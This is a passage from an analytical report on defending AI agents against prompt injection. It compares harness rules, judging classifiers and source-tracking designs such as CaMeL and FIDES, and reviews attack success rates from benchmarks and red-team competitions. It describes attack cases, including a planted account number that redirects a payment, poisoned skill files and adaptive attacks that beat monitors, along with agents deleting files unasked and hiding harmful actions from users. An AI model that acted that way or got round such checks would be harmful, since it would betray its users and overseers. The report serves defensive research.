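If a user asks for a summary of a report and the agent then tries to delete the report, the kernel pauses the deletion because the request only gave permission to read. The same happens whether the agent was attacked or was trying to clean up without being asked. But step 3 makes Argus partly an approval classifier. The judging model reads file names and command arguments that an attacker may have written, so it can make the same mistakes as other model judges.

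### How well they stopped attacks

Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026), in *LivePI*, ran OpenClaw on a real server with test accounts for email and three chat services, and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. They tried 169 attacks on each of five models, with success rates ranging from 10.7 per cent (Claude Opus 4.6) to 29.6 per cent (Gemini 3.1 Pro). All 15 attacks through group chats worked on every model because the harness gave strangers' messages the user's role.

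The researchers' defence has two layers. The first searches incoming text for known injection patterns. The second applies fixed rules to each tool call and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. They added seven rules of their own to protect things like the wallet and the firewall. They tested the defence on only one model.

| Defence | Agent's model | Attacks | Success without it | Success with it | Effect on ordinary work |
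|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 39.9% | 1.0% | About as many tasks completed |
| ClawGuard | Average of five | 84 in skill files, which teach an agent new tasks | 34.3% | 8.3% | 87.4% of the usual tasks completed |
| ClawGuard | Average of five | 438 in tool descriptions | 37.9% | 10.5% | As above |
| LivePI's two layers | GPT-5.3-Codex | 169 on a live system | 27.2% | 0% | 9 of 899 calls held or blocked |
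| Argus | GPT-5.1 | 111 through shell commands | 97.3% | 44.1% | Tasks completed: 98.4% before, 98.2% after |
| Argus | Claude Opus 4.7 | The same 111 | 8.1% | 0% | Tasks completed: 96.8% before and after |

LivePI's zero is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers wrote the rules to fit the attacks in their own test and didn't let the attacks adapt. They also counted a call held for a person's approval as a success for the defence, although people often approve dangerous calls. Still, the result shows that simple rules can do a great deal for a firm that knows what it is protecting and from what. The low rate of interruptions is also less impressive than it looks, because the seven rules didn't cover many of the tools that the ordinary tasks used.

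ClawGuard was also tested against fixed attacks. On AgentDojo, the five models used (DeepSeek-V3.2, MiniMax-M2.5, Qwen3.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) resisted at least 96 per cent of attacks without ClawGuard, so it had little left to stop there. In the security tests, the researchers automatically refused every call that needed the user's approval. With these refusals, the agents completed 87.4 per cent of the ordinary tasks they could otherwise do, but only 78.5 per cent on the web, where they more often need resources the request didn't name. Allowing up to three approvals per task raised the overall figure to 95.1 per cent. But the researchers didn't run the attacks with approvals allowed, so the low attack success rates apply only to the setup with automatic refusals.

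Shi and colleagues tested the opposite case and approved every proposal to loosen the rules. Progent still let through only 1 per cent of attacks on AgentDojo. The figure was 2.5 per cent when the first set of rules stayed in force throughout, and zero when a careful person reviewed the rules. Three kinds of adaptive attack on the model that writes the rules, one of them automated, raised the success rate only slightly. This is the best evidence here that such rules withstand an attacker who knows about them, though most of it comes from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. With Claude Sonnet 4, which was already harder to hijack, Progent cut the success rate from 6.8 to 0.5 per cent.

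The results for Argus are weaker but come from a harsher test. Kashyap and colleagues ran every attack five times and counted it as successful if it worked at least once. Argus cut the attack success rate from 55.9 to 27.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 56.8 to 36.9 per cent with GLM-5.2, but it also raised an alarm in 28 per cent of harmless runs with GLM-5.2. They report a rate of 38.9 per cent for GPT-5.1 with Argus, but that average includes 15 attacks on the monitoring itself that the figure without Argus leaves out. With GPT-5.1, Argus stopped all 15 attacks meant to make the agent run the attacker's commands. It stopped only 3 of the 15 that arrived in search results and were meant to send information out, because legitimate tasks also involve searches and web requests.

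Six of the attacks probed Argus's own rules for permitting connections. With Claude Opus 4.7, Argus reduced the number that succeeded from three to none. It made no difference with GPT-5.1 or GLM-5.2, and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 the number rose from two to three. Six attacks are too few to measure a rate, but these results give no reason to expect the main results to hold against an attacker who studies the system. All attempts to switch Argus off failed, which is an advantage of running it where the agent can't access it.

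### What the rules cost, and who writes better ones

Tsai and Bagdasarian gave an agent based on Gemini 1.5 Pro 20 office tasks, five times each. It completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no rules, 12.0 with rules written for each request, and 12.2 with a fixed rule that forbade only deletion. With a fixed rule against changing anything, it completed none, because every task involved writing something. The researchers also planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security problems. Without rules, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort mail. With rules for each request, it could forward them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. This shows that such rules can block an injected instruction, but a single email that never adapts is weak evidence of how well they would stop other attacks.

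Wang and colleagues tested rules against dangerous requests from the user, with no injection. In one test, an agent controlled a simulated household robot, and the requests included pouring water onto a laptop. Rules written by experts stopped every hazardous task, but the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules from examples, about 96 per cent of the actions they stopped were hazardous, but they missed 29 per cent of the hazards. Models have improved a lot since o1, so rules written by newer ones may miss fewer hazards.

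Better rules of this kind would still miss attacks that need no forbidden action. Zhao, Li and colleagues looked at the skill-file attacks that ClawGuard failed to stop with GPT-5.4. One skill told the agent to give environmentally friendly websites a high score without reviewing them. Another told it to remove paragraphs that mentioned the climate when editing a document. The agent used only tools and files that the user's task required, and the harm was in what it wrote.

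## How tracking the source of data stops injected instructions

The harness can stop the Monday payment because the firm keeps a register of its suppliers' account numbers. The firm has no such list for the text of a reply, the web page a task requires or the recipient of a report. Some designs restrict which sources of text may influence an action, so nobody has to list every acceptable value or recognise an attack. The simplest designs rule out dangerous combinations of abilities.

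### Combinations to avoid

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. If an agent has all three, text planted by an attacker can get it to collect the private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. The ability to send data is the hardest to remove, because any tool that makes web requests can carry data out, and so can a link that the user clicks. Willison aimed the warning at people who combine tools from different makers, because no single maker can protect them from this combination.

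The trifecta covers stolen data, but the Monday attacker wants money. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is broader. Within one session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it changes something or communicates externally.

An agent that needs all three must not work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs some other reliable check. An agent may also change which of the three it has during a session, as long as it can't change back. For example, it could browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

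The office assistant has all three properties. It needs A to read suppliers' invoices and B to use the bank account, so the firm would have to remove C. The assistant would then prepare the payments and the manager would release them. The firm would again rely on a person to notice an unfamiliar account number, and Meta warns that users may approve actions without checking them. The rule doesn't help on Tuesday either, because an assistant that reads only the manager's messages and the firm's own files has just B and C, and it can still delete the bookkeeping.

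### Two models and a controller

Meta's rule applies to the whole agent, so one email from a stranger restricts everything the agent does afterwards. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting the agent into two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads untrusted text, but has no tools. Between them is a controller, which is ordinary software. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, they work like this:

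1. The privileged model requests the latest email. The controller fetches it and stores it under the name `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller gives the email's text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
3. The privileged model tells the controller to display `$VAR2`, and the controller shows the user the summary.

The privileged model sees only the names of the variables, so instructions in the email can't reach it. The only exception is when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed set of categories, in which case the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model.

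Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single bug that exposes the privileged model to untrusted text removes the protection. A user can also paste an attacker's text into the request.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state the principle behind such designs in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, which is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models, so each of their six patterns gives up some generality.

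| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker's text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it is in the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change what those calls contain, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
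| Dual LLM | The privileged model handles untrusted text by name only | Change the text or values that the quarantined model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program in advance | Change the values that the program passes along |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the action chosen before the removal |

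In one of the paper's examples, an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounting department. Under map-reduce, one model reads each file and answers only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. The worst a malicious file can do is be counted as an invoice, which the attacker could achieve more easily by sending a real one. But the accounting department still has to pay the invoices, which is the dangerous part. An agent that did this would need an account number, which a yes-or-no answer can't contain.

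A fixed plan can also give less protection than it appears to. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that commits in advance to using only the commands for finding and moving files. An attacker could still use planted text to make it find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

### CaMeL and the tampered invoice

The two-model pattern has a similar weakness. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model never sees the notes, but the quarantined model has to extract the address from them. Text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address, and the controller then sends the document there.

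Researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out this flaw in 2025 and built a system called CaMeL to fix it. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request, and nothing else, and writes a program in a restricted version of Python.
2. A special interpreter runs the program.
3. Where the program needs a value from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model and specifies the form of the answer, such as an email address.
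4. The interpreter attaches tags to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their sources.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. It then makes the call, refuses it or asks the user.

CaMeL is short for "capabilities for machine learning". Its capabilities are the tags on the data, whereas Hardy's were tokens that granted the right to use a file.

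On Monday, the privileged model might turn the manager's request into this program:

```
for invoice in get_invoices(received="last week"):
    bill = query_quarantined_llm(
        "Find the supplier, account and amount", invoice,
        output_schema=Bill)
    pay_invoice(supplier=bill.supplier,
                account=bill.account,
                amount=bill.amount)
```

The firm's policy for `pay_invoice` might require the account number to come from the manager or the supplier register. When the program gets to the Marsh Print invoice, the quarantined model reads the planted text and returns account 9026. The interpreter has recorded that `bill.account` came from an outside document, so it stops before the payment and asks the manager. The planted text can't trigger other actions, such as emailing the firm's files to the attacker, because the program doesn't include them and the quarantined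 model has no tools.

But it would also stop the legitimate payment to account 4471, because that number comes from the same kind of document. Source tracking doesn't show whether an account number is correct. The program could instead take only the supplier's name from the invoice and look up the account in the register. The invoice would still influence which account is chosen, so the policy would have to accept any account in the register, whichever document supplied the name. An attacker could then inflate the amount or get the firm to pay a different registered supplier, but couldn't add a new account.

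For this one payment, CaMeL does no better than a rule that compares the account number with the register. But CaMeL also prevents the attacker from adding steps to the program, and its interpreter tracks every value, including those for which the firm has no register. It also improves privacy, because the company that runs the privileged model sees only the user's request, and a smaller quarantined model could run on the user's own machine.

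Somebody has to write and maintain the policies. The CaMeL paper acknowledges this drawback, along with the familiar problem of users who approve everything. Willison nevertheless considered CaMeL the first credible defence that didn't just add more AI.

### FIDES and its labels

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return. That rules out requests such as "read my mail and do whatever is urgent". Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe FIDES, a Microsoft system, in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. FIDES keeps the ordinary agent loop, letting the model choose its next step as it goes, and controls that choice by labelling the data.

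Each piece of data has two labels. The integrity label is either T for trusted or U for untrusted. The confidentiality label is the set of people who may read the data. When the agent combines two pieces of data, ordinary code computes the label of the result with an operation written ⊔:

- T ⊔ U = U, so anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted.
- {manager, bookkeeper, owner} ⊔ {manager, bookkeeper, auditor} = {manager, bookkeeper}, so only people who may read both originals may read the result.

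A policy sets a limit π for the tool and for each of its arguments. Write x ⊑ y if data labelled x may go wherever data labelled y may go. If ℓ is the label of the decision to call the tool and ℓᵢ the label of the i-th argument, the call goes ahead only if

ℓ ⊑ π and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every i.

In practice, two kinds of policy cover most tools. The first allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if untrusted data did not influence the decision to take it, and can also require that the action's arguments come from trusted sources. The second allows a tool to send data out only if every recipient is permitted to read that data.

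These checks severely limit an ordinary agent. Once it has read an email from outside, its whole conversation is untrusted, and it can make no more payments. FIDES therefore stores untrusted data in variables, as in the two-model pattern, and leaves the rest where the model can read it. The model can pass a variable to a tool, have a quarantined model answer a question about it, or open it. Opening it makes the conversation untrusted from then on.

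The labels can also record how much information an answer could carry. If the agent uses the quarantined model to check whether an email requests a meeting, the answer is yes or no. An attacker can make that answer wrong but can't fit an instruction into it, so a policy may let the agent act on it.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. They counted 152 successful attacks on the undefended agent and none on FIDES. AgentDojo's own scoring gave FIDES three, which the researchers excluded because the policy had permitted the action, nothing had really happened, or the attack had only altered some text. An ordinary agent with the same policy checks also had no successful attacks, while FIDES with the checks switched off had 21. So the security comes from the checks, and the variables are there to save some of the agent's usefulness:

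| Workplace | Tasks completed, no defence | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES | Share of tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

The paper's headline result is that FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks than a basic agent with the same policy checks. Averaged over the four workplaces, FIDES completed 50 per cent of its tasks, the basic agent with checks 42 per cent and the undefended agent 84 per cent. Many of the banking failures were intentional, because the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file and FIDES did not let the file's contents determine the agent's actions. Others happened because GPT-4o confused the variables, which a better model should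 do less often. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks, compared with 41 per cent with GPT-4o.

The zero result depends on two choices. The researchers marked as untrusted every kind of field that AgentDojo's attacks use, which is harder to do in a real mailbox, where the attacks aren't known in advance. Their policies also didn't check the arguments of calls. Under such a policy, FIDES could make the Monday payment to account 9026. The decision to pay would be trusted because the manager asked for the payment, and the false account number would reach the bank in a variable the model never read. A policy requiring a trusted account number would stop this payment, but it would also stop the honest one unless the number came from a trusted source.

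### Winning back lost usefulness

Kolluri and colleagues, including several creators of FIDES, think the comparison with an undefended agent is unfair because that agent makes every payment unsupervised in a benchmark, while in many real products it has to ask a person first. They therefore measured the share of AgentDojo tasks that each agent could finish without asking anyone. With the o3-mini model, an ordinary agent that must ask before every consequential action finished 24.3 per cent, and FIDES finished 50.1 per cent.

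Their own system, Prudentia, finished 59.1 per cent. It tells the model what the policies are, so the model can plan around them, and makes it justify opening a variable, but adds no enforcement to FIDES. It also lets the model ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If an email contains a list of ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of approving each job. With o4-mini, the approvals needed across the benchmark fell from 36.8 to 19.2, while the share of tasks completed fell slightly, from 75.7 to 73.2 per cent.

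The researchers counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed that a person would stop any harmful action. The experiments on human approval make that assumption doubtful. A mistake also matters more when the person is vouching for a document. If the manager vouches for the tampered invoice, its planted text becomes trusted, and no later check will flag it.

Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, try to reduce the need for approval by deciding which sources to trust separately for each task:

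1. Before any task, a model lists the tools that change something and the arguments through which an attacker could do harm. It gives each argument a default rule, and people review the list.
2. When a request arrives, another model reads it together with trusted facts about the user's account. It may adjust the rules. It might require a value to appear in the request, or also accept values from a source the user named or from the user's own records.
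3. While the agent works, ordinary code records the source of everything it reads. It relies on evidence such as a verified sender address and ignores what the text claims about itself.
4. Before a call that changes something, ordinary code checks that each protected value appears, whole, in an accepted source. If an accepted email mentions notevil.com, for instance, the agent still can't send data to evil.com.

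ROPE checks only the values the agent finally uses, so the agent can read everything and change its plans as it goes. Suppose the rule for `pay_invoice` accepts accounts from the firm's record of past payments. ROPE would allow account 4471, which the firm has paid before, and refuse 9026. It would also refuse the first payment to any new supplier. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a user asks the agent to pay an electricity bill, and the payee's account number appears only in the bill. ROPE refused the payment, although there was no attack. Of the 96 ordinary tasks that failed after a refusal, 83 failed because the right value was available only in text that an attacker could have written.

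On AgentDyn, where some third-party instructions are helpful, ROPE cut the attack success rate with GPT-4o-mini from 49.6 to 0.3 per cent, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 46.7 to 36.7 per cent. Adaptive attacks made almost no difference to the attack success rate against ROPE. With Qwen3-235B, they raised the rate from 7.1 to 28.5 per cent against DRIFT, a defence in which a model judges departures from a plan.

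These results depend on using a strong model, Claude Opus 4.8, to set the rules. With Gemini 3 Flash in that role, 5.8 per cent of attacks succeeded because it loosened the rules far too often. When Ma and colleagues then prevented the rule-setting model from loosening any default, no attack succeeded, but with the cheaper models the agent completed only 15 to 18 per cent of its ordinary tasks.

*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* describes a system called SARA, which applies the paper's distinction between inducing an action and authorising it. One model turns the user's request into a list of permitted effects, such as "send the quarterly report to Alice". A second model reads each tool result without seeing the request and checks whether the text by itself would prompt a particular action. If it would, SARA stores that action and its arguments, and from then on reviews every call that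 would change something. The call must fit the request, follow from earlier permitted steps, and use arguments that the request or those steps support.

An argument, such as an account number, that first arrived in an outsider's instruction can't gain support just because it appears again later. Without this restriction, an attacker's account number could appear in an invoice, then in the agent's notes, and then look like an ordinary fact of the task. Removing the restriction raised the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 0.06 to 0.65 per cent.

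The paper also ran CaMeL on the same tasks with two inexpensive models:

| Test and model | Attacks that worked: no defence | CaMeL | SARA | Ordinary tasks completed: no defence | CaMeL | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 15.79% | 0.11% | 0.06% | 72.5% | 40.9% | 66.7% |
| AgentDojo, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 33.28% | 0.28% | 0.62% | 87.7% | 71.7% | 81.2% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 16.07% | 0.12% | 0.17% | 65.0% | 25.3% | 56.0% |
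| AgentDyn, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 30.91% | 0.21% | 0.63% | 79.0% | 49.4% | 67.1% |

CaMeL was about as secure as SARA but completed far fewer tasks, especially on AgentDyn. Ma and colleagues report that it completed no tasks there. They used 60 tasks and SARA's evaluation used 141, which may explain part of the difference, but CaMeL's usefulness clearly depends a lot on how testers set it up. CaMeL compares better with an undefended agent when attacks are present. With Gemini on AgentDojo, it completed 77.9 per cent of the users' tasks under attack, while the undefended agent completed 57.4 per cent.

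SARA strikes a better balance, but language models make its decisions, so it offers no formal guarantee. It was tested with four fixed styles of attack, not adaptive ones, and it roughly doubled the amount of text that models had to process. On Monday, SARA should stop the payment if the planted text contains an instruction to pay account 9026. But if the attacker prints 9026 where the invoice normally shows the account number, there may be no instruction to detect, and SARA isn't designed to stop attacks that work only by supplying false data.

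### What the designs guarantee

CaMeL and FIDES guarantee that untrusted text can't cause an action that the policy reserves for trusted sources. This holds no matter how the attacker words the text or how often they try, as long as the labels are right, the policy covers every dangerous tool and argument, and the enforcing code has no errors. For ROPE, Ma and colleagues prove a narrower guarantee that every value in an argument protected by source appears in the user's request, in content from a source the user named, or in the user's own records. The proof assumes that the platform identifies sources correctly, outsiders can't write to the trusted parts of the records, and the list of dangerous tools and arguments is complete.

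These defenses don't ensure that a document's content is true. A quarantined model can return a false total or an empty summary, and the agent will pass it on. If a thief takes over Marsh Print's real mailbox, an email with a new account number will come from a verified sender. An attacker may also be able to make the agent choose the wrong value from several permitted ones.

The text an agent writes can also do harm. Across all the models and both benchmarks, 51 of the standard attacks succeeded against ROPE. In 23, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel to the user, which required no tool call. In another 21, the agent sent harmful content to a permitted destination, such as a phishing link in a message to a colleague the user had named. In the last seven, the user had let a sensitive value depend entirely on a document that the attacker could write.

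FIDES also leaves a gap in secrecy. It blocks direct copying of secret data, but an observer who sees which calls the agent makes may still infer something about that data. If the assistant emails the bookkeeper only when a salary is above £50,000, even a blank email reveals that the salary is above that amount. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean forbidding almost every visible action after the agent has read a secret. Schneider's result implies that a monitor watching a single run can't exactly enforce a policy against such inferences.

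Source tracking doesn't stop an agent from acting on a misread request. On Tuesday, "clear out the old accounts" comes from the manager, and the folder's name comes from the firm's files. If the privileged model in CaMeL takes the request to mean deletion, it writes the deletion into the program, and the interpreter runs it with every value correctly marked as trusted. FIDES would allow the call for the same reason. Kolluri and colleagues say that tracking information can't catch hallucinations or misinterpretations, so it can replace human approval as a defence against attackers but not as a check on the agent's mistakes.

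ROPE would probably refuse Tuesday's deletion because the manager never named a folder. By default, it allows no target for an irreversible action unless the model that sets the rules finds one in the request. The refusal wouldn't depend on where the folder's name came from. But the model that sets the rules could still choose the wrong folder, as any model could when writing rules from a vague request.

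## How often attacked agents obey injected instructions

Source tracking can block injected instructions whatever their wording, but it makes an agent less useful. A firm has little reason to accept that loss if training alone makes its agent ignore nearly every attack. Published attack success rates have fallen sharply in a year, and some are now well under 1 per cent. Whether a firm can rely on these rates depends mostly on who attacked the agent and how many tries they had.

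### A public competition

Much of the best public evidence comes from competitions run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 people spent three weeks attacking 13 models for a share of $40,000. Britain's AI Security Institute and several AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, helped design the competition.

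Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary task, such as sorting mail or fixing a bug. The participant controlled part of one thing the agent would read, such as an email or a web page. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in the final reply to the user. In most scenarios, code checked the action and a language model scored the reply.

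Excluding duplicates, participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rate per scenario was much higher. Participants succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

These figures understate how often the agents obeyed, because an attack that the agent revealed to its user usually didn't count as successful. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts, and in about half of those its reply also passed the check. The more robust models carried out the action in 1 to 3 per cent of attempts.

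In other ways, the rules favoured the attacker. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew exactly which tool call they had to produce. The criminal who tampers with the Marsh Print invoice has to guess both the conversation and the tool call. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single planted text, not an estimate of how often attacks work in real life. But the bound holds only for attackers no better than the participants, who were still finding successful attacks against every model at a roughly steady pace when the competition closed.

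OpenAI expects very intelligent models to resist manipulation well, but the competition gives that idea only weak support. More capable models resisted attacks slightly better on average, but the relationship could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 score similarly on a test of hard science questions, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Attack success depended more on which company had trained the model. This supports the case for training, since the companies' methods seem to make a real difference, but it gives less reason to expect the problem to go away as models become more capable.

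The organisers also replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. Of the 44 that had beaten Opus 4.5, between 44 and 81 per cent worked on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest, and none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. A bank whose customers use assistants from several suppliers can't count on those assistants failing independently.

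### The benchmark that followed

Gray Swan turns the attacks from its competitions into a benchmark, a fixed collection that testers can replay on newer models. The version Anthropic used in July 2026 had 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they tended to work on more than one model. The attacks are designed to make the agent do something irreversible, such as leaking private data, destroying files or sending money.

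The table gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. The July figures come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, except the Fable 5 figure, which comes from an article about the same test in The Decoder, a technology news site. The September figures come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and are based on a larger set of 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks.

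| Model | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | – | 9.2% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | – |

Anthropic published this comparison, in which its own models did best. In July it tested the Claude models without additional safeguards and the others through their developers' public services, which may include safeguards. This difference, if it had any effect, should have helped Anthropic's competitors. Gray Swan ran the September tests itself.

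A model also does worse on attacks that people developed against it. Gemini 3.1 Pro had been a target in the competition that supplied the July attacks, and Anthropic warned that the model's result wasn't comparable. Anthropic left every model that had been a target out of the September test. The remaining gap between Claude and most other models is too large to explain by these details. Against most of the other developers' models in the September test, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 24 to 53 per cent of the time.

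The rates for Opus 5 and Fable 5 more than doubled between July and September. The most likely reason is the larger collection of attacks. Opus 5's rate of 2.0 per cent therefore depended both on the model and on which 1,130 attacks Gray Swan had selected.

### Attackers that learn

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks can make it look much stronger than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences, including StruQ and Meta-SecAlign, two of the training methods described earlier. Against most of the 12, the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

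Anthropic therefore also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that improves with training. In the coding test, Shade trains on 40 scenarios against older Claude models. Gray Swan then runs it against the newest models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each, so its attacks are well adapted to the scenarios but not to the new models. In the computer-use test, where the agent works through a screen, Shade optimises its attacks directly against the test cases.

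In July, 0.56 per cent of Shade's attempts in the coding test succeeded against Opus 5, compared with 7.03 per cent against Opus 4.8. But at least one attempt succeeded against Opus 5 in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Both models reasoned step by step before acting, which Anthropic calls thinking.

### Why the successes cluster

If every attempt had the same independent chance of working, 200 attempts at 0.56 per cent would succeed at least once with probability

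1 − (1 − 0.0056)^200 ≈ 67 per cent

or in about 27 of the 40 scenarios. The real number was less than half of that. The same calculation for Anthropic's other July tests of Opus 5 gives a similar result:

| Test | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios that should fall if attempts were independent | Scenarios that fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 27 of 40 | 13 |
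| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 9 of 14 | 1 |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 41 of 129 | 11 |

The successful attacks were concentrated in a few scenarios. In computer use, all 15 or so came from one scenario. In the browser test, all of the roughly 48 successes came from 11 of the 129 scenarios. Those 11 scenarios had 110 attempts in total, of which about 43 per cent succeeded.

The agent is therefore safer on most tasks than its average suggests, but far more dangerous on a few. Users can't tell which tasks those are, though an attacker may be able to find out by buying the same product and testing attacks on it.

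The earlier estimate that a hundred attempts would beat GPT-6 Astra 19 per cent of the time assumed that the attempts were independent. If Astra's failures cluster as Opus 5's do, fewer than 19 per cent of firms would be robbed, but a firm whose daily work included one of the weak scenarios might lose money after a handful of attempts. Astra's developer would at least have a specific weakness to fix, either by retraining the model on that scenario or by removing the tool that makes it dangerous.

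Older models show the same pattern at higher rates. VentureBeat reported that in one test from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. At that rate, at least one of 200 independent attempts would almost certainly succeed. The actual success rate over 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards.

### What auto mode added in the browser

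The browser test used attacks by professional testers on agents running in Claude Cowork, an Anthropic product for office work. It is the clearest public evidence for a second judge, because some of the models failed often enough without one to give it something to catch:

| Model, July 2026 | Scenarios that fell without safeguards | With auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81 of 129 | 1 |
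| Claude Mythos 5 | 71 of 129 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11 of 129 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 of 129 | 0 |

Mythos 5 obeyed the attacker in roughly 380 of 1,290 attempts without auto mode and in none with it. Auto mode combines a probe that warns about suspicious tool results with a classifier that can block actions. Opus 5 failed in 11 scenarios without auto mode, and attacks had a success rate of zero with it. The Decoder's headline cited the zero rate when it suggested that Opus 5 might have solved prompt injection in the browser.

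The Mythos 5 result also shows the risk of relying on one benchmark. In June, Anthropic had reported that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on an outside benchmark from Gray Swan. A firm that chose its browser agent based on that result would have picked a model that, by itself, failed in more than half of Anthropic's browser scenarios.

With no failures in 129 scenarios, the true share of scenarios in which an attack would succeed could still be about 2.3 per cent. Anthropic repeated the test in September with 110 scenarios. Auto mode again stopped every attack on Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, but one attack on Fable 5 succeeded. Anthropic had found the September attacks by testing an older model, Opus 4.7, and then replayed them on the newer ones. Attackers trying to beat the probe, the classifier and the model together might succeed more often.

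### The stronger attacker

In September Gray Swan built a new version of Shade for the coding test, which trained for longer on more varied attacks. It had the same 40 scenarios and the same 200 attempts at each. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded, with thinking on:

| Model | Earlier Shade | Stronger Shade | Stronger Shade, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
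| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5's failure rate was 0.56 per cent in July and 90.93 per cent in September, though its training hadn't changed. Most of the difference comes from the attacker, a stronger Shade, and some from how Anthropic ran the tests. Even with the probes, the stronger Shade succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios against Opus 5 and in 36 against Fable 5.1.

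Anthropic regards this attacker as a stress test, with conditions far more generous than real ones, because Shade practises on the exact scenarios in which Gray Swan then measures it. That is a fair reason not to treat 90.93 per cent as a forecast. The 0.56 per cent figure isn't a reliable forecast either, because it came from the same 40 scenarios and a similar attacker with less practice. Criminals can't practise on a firm's own mailbox, but they could practise on a similar setup, since many firms use agents in standard ways and popular coding tools are easy to copy.

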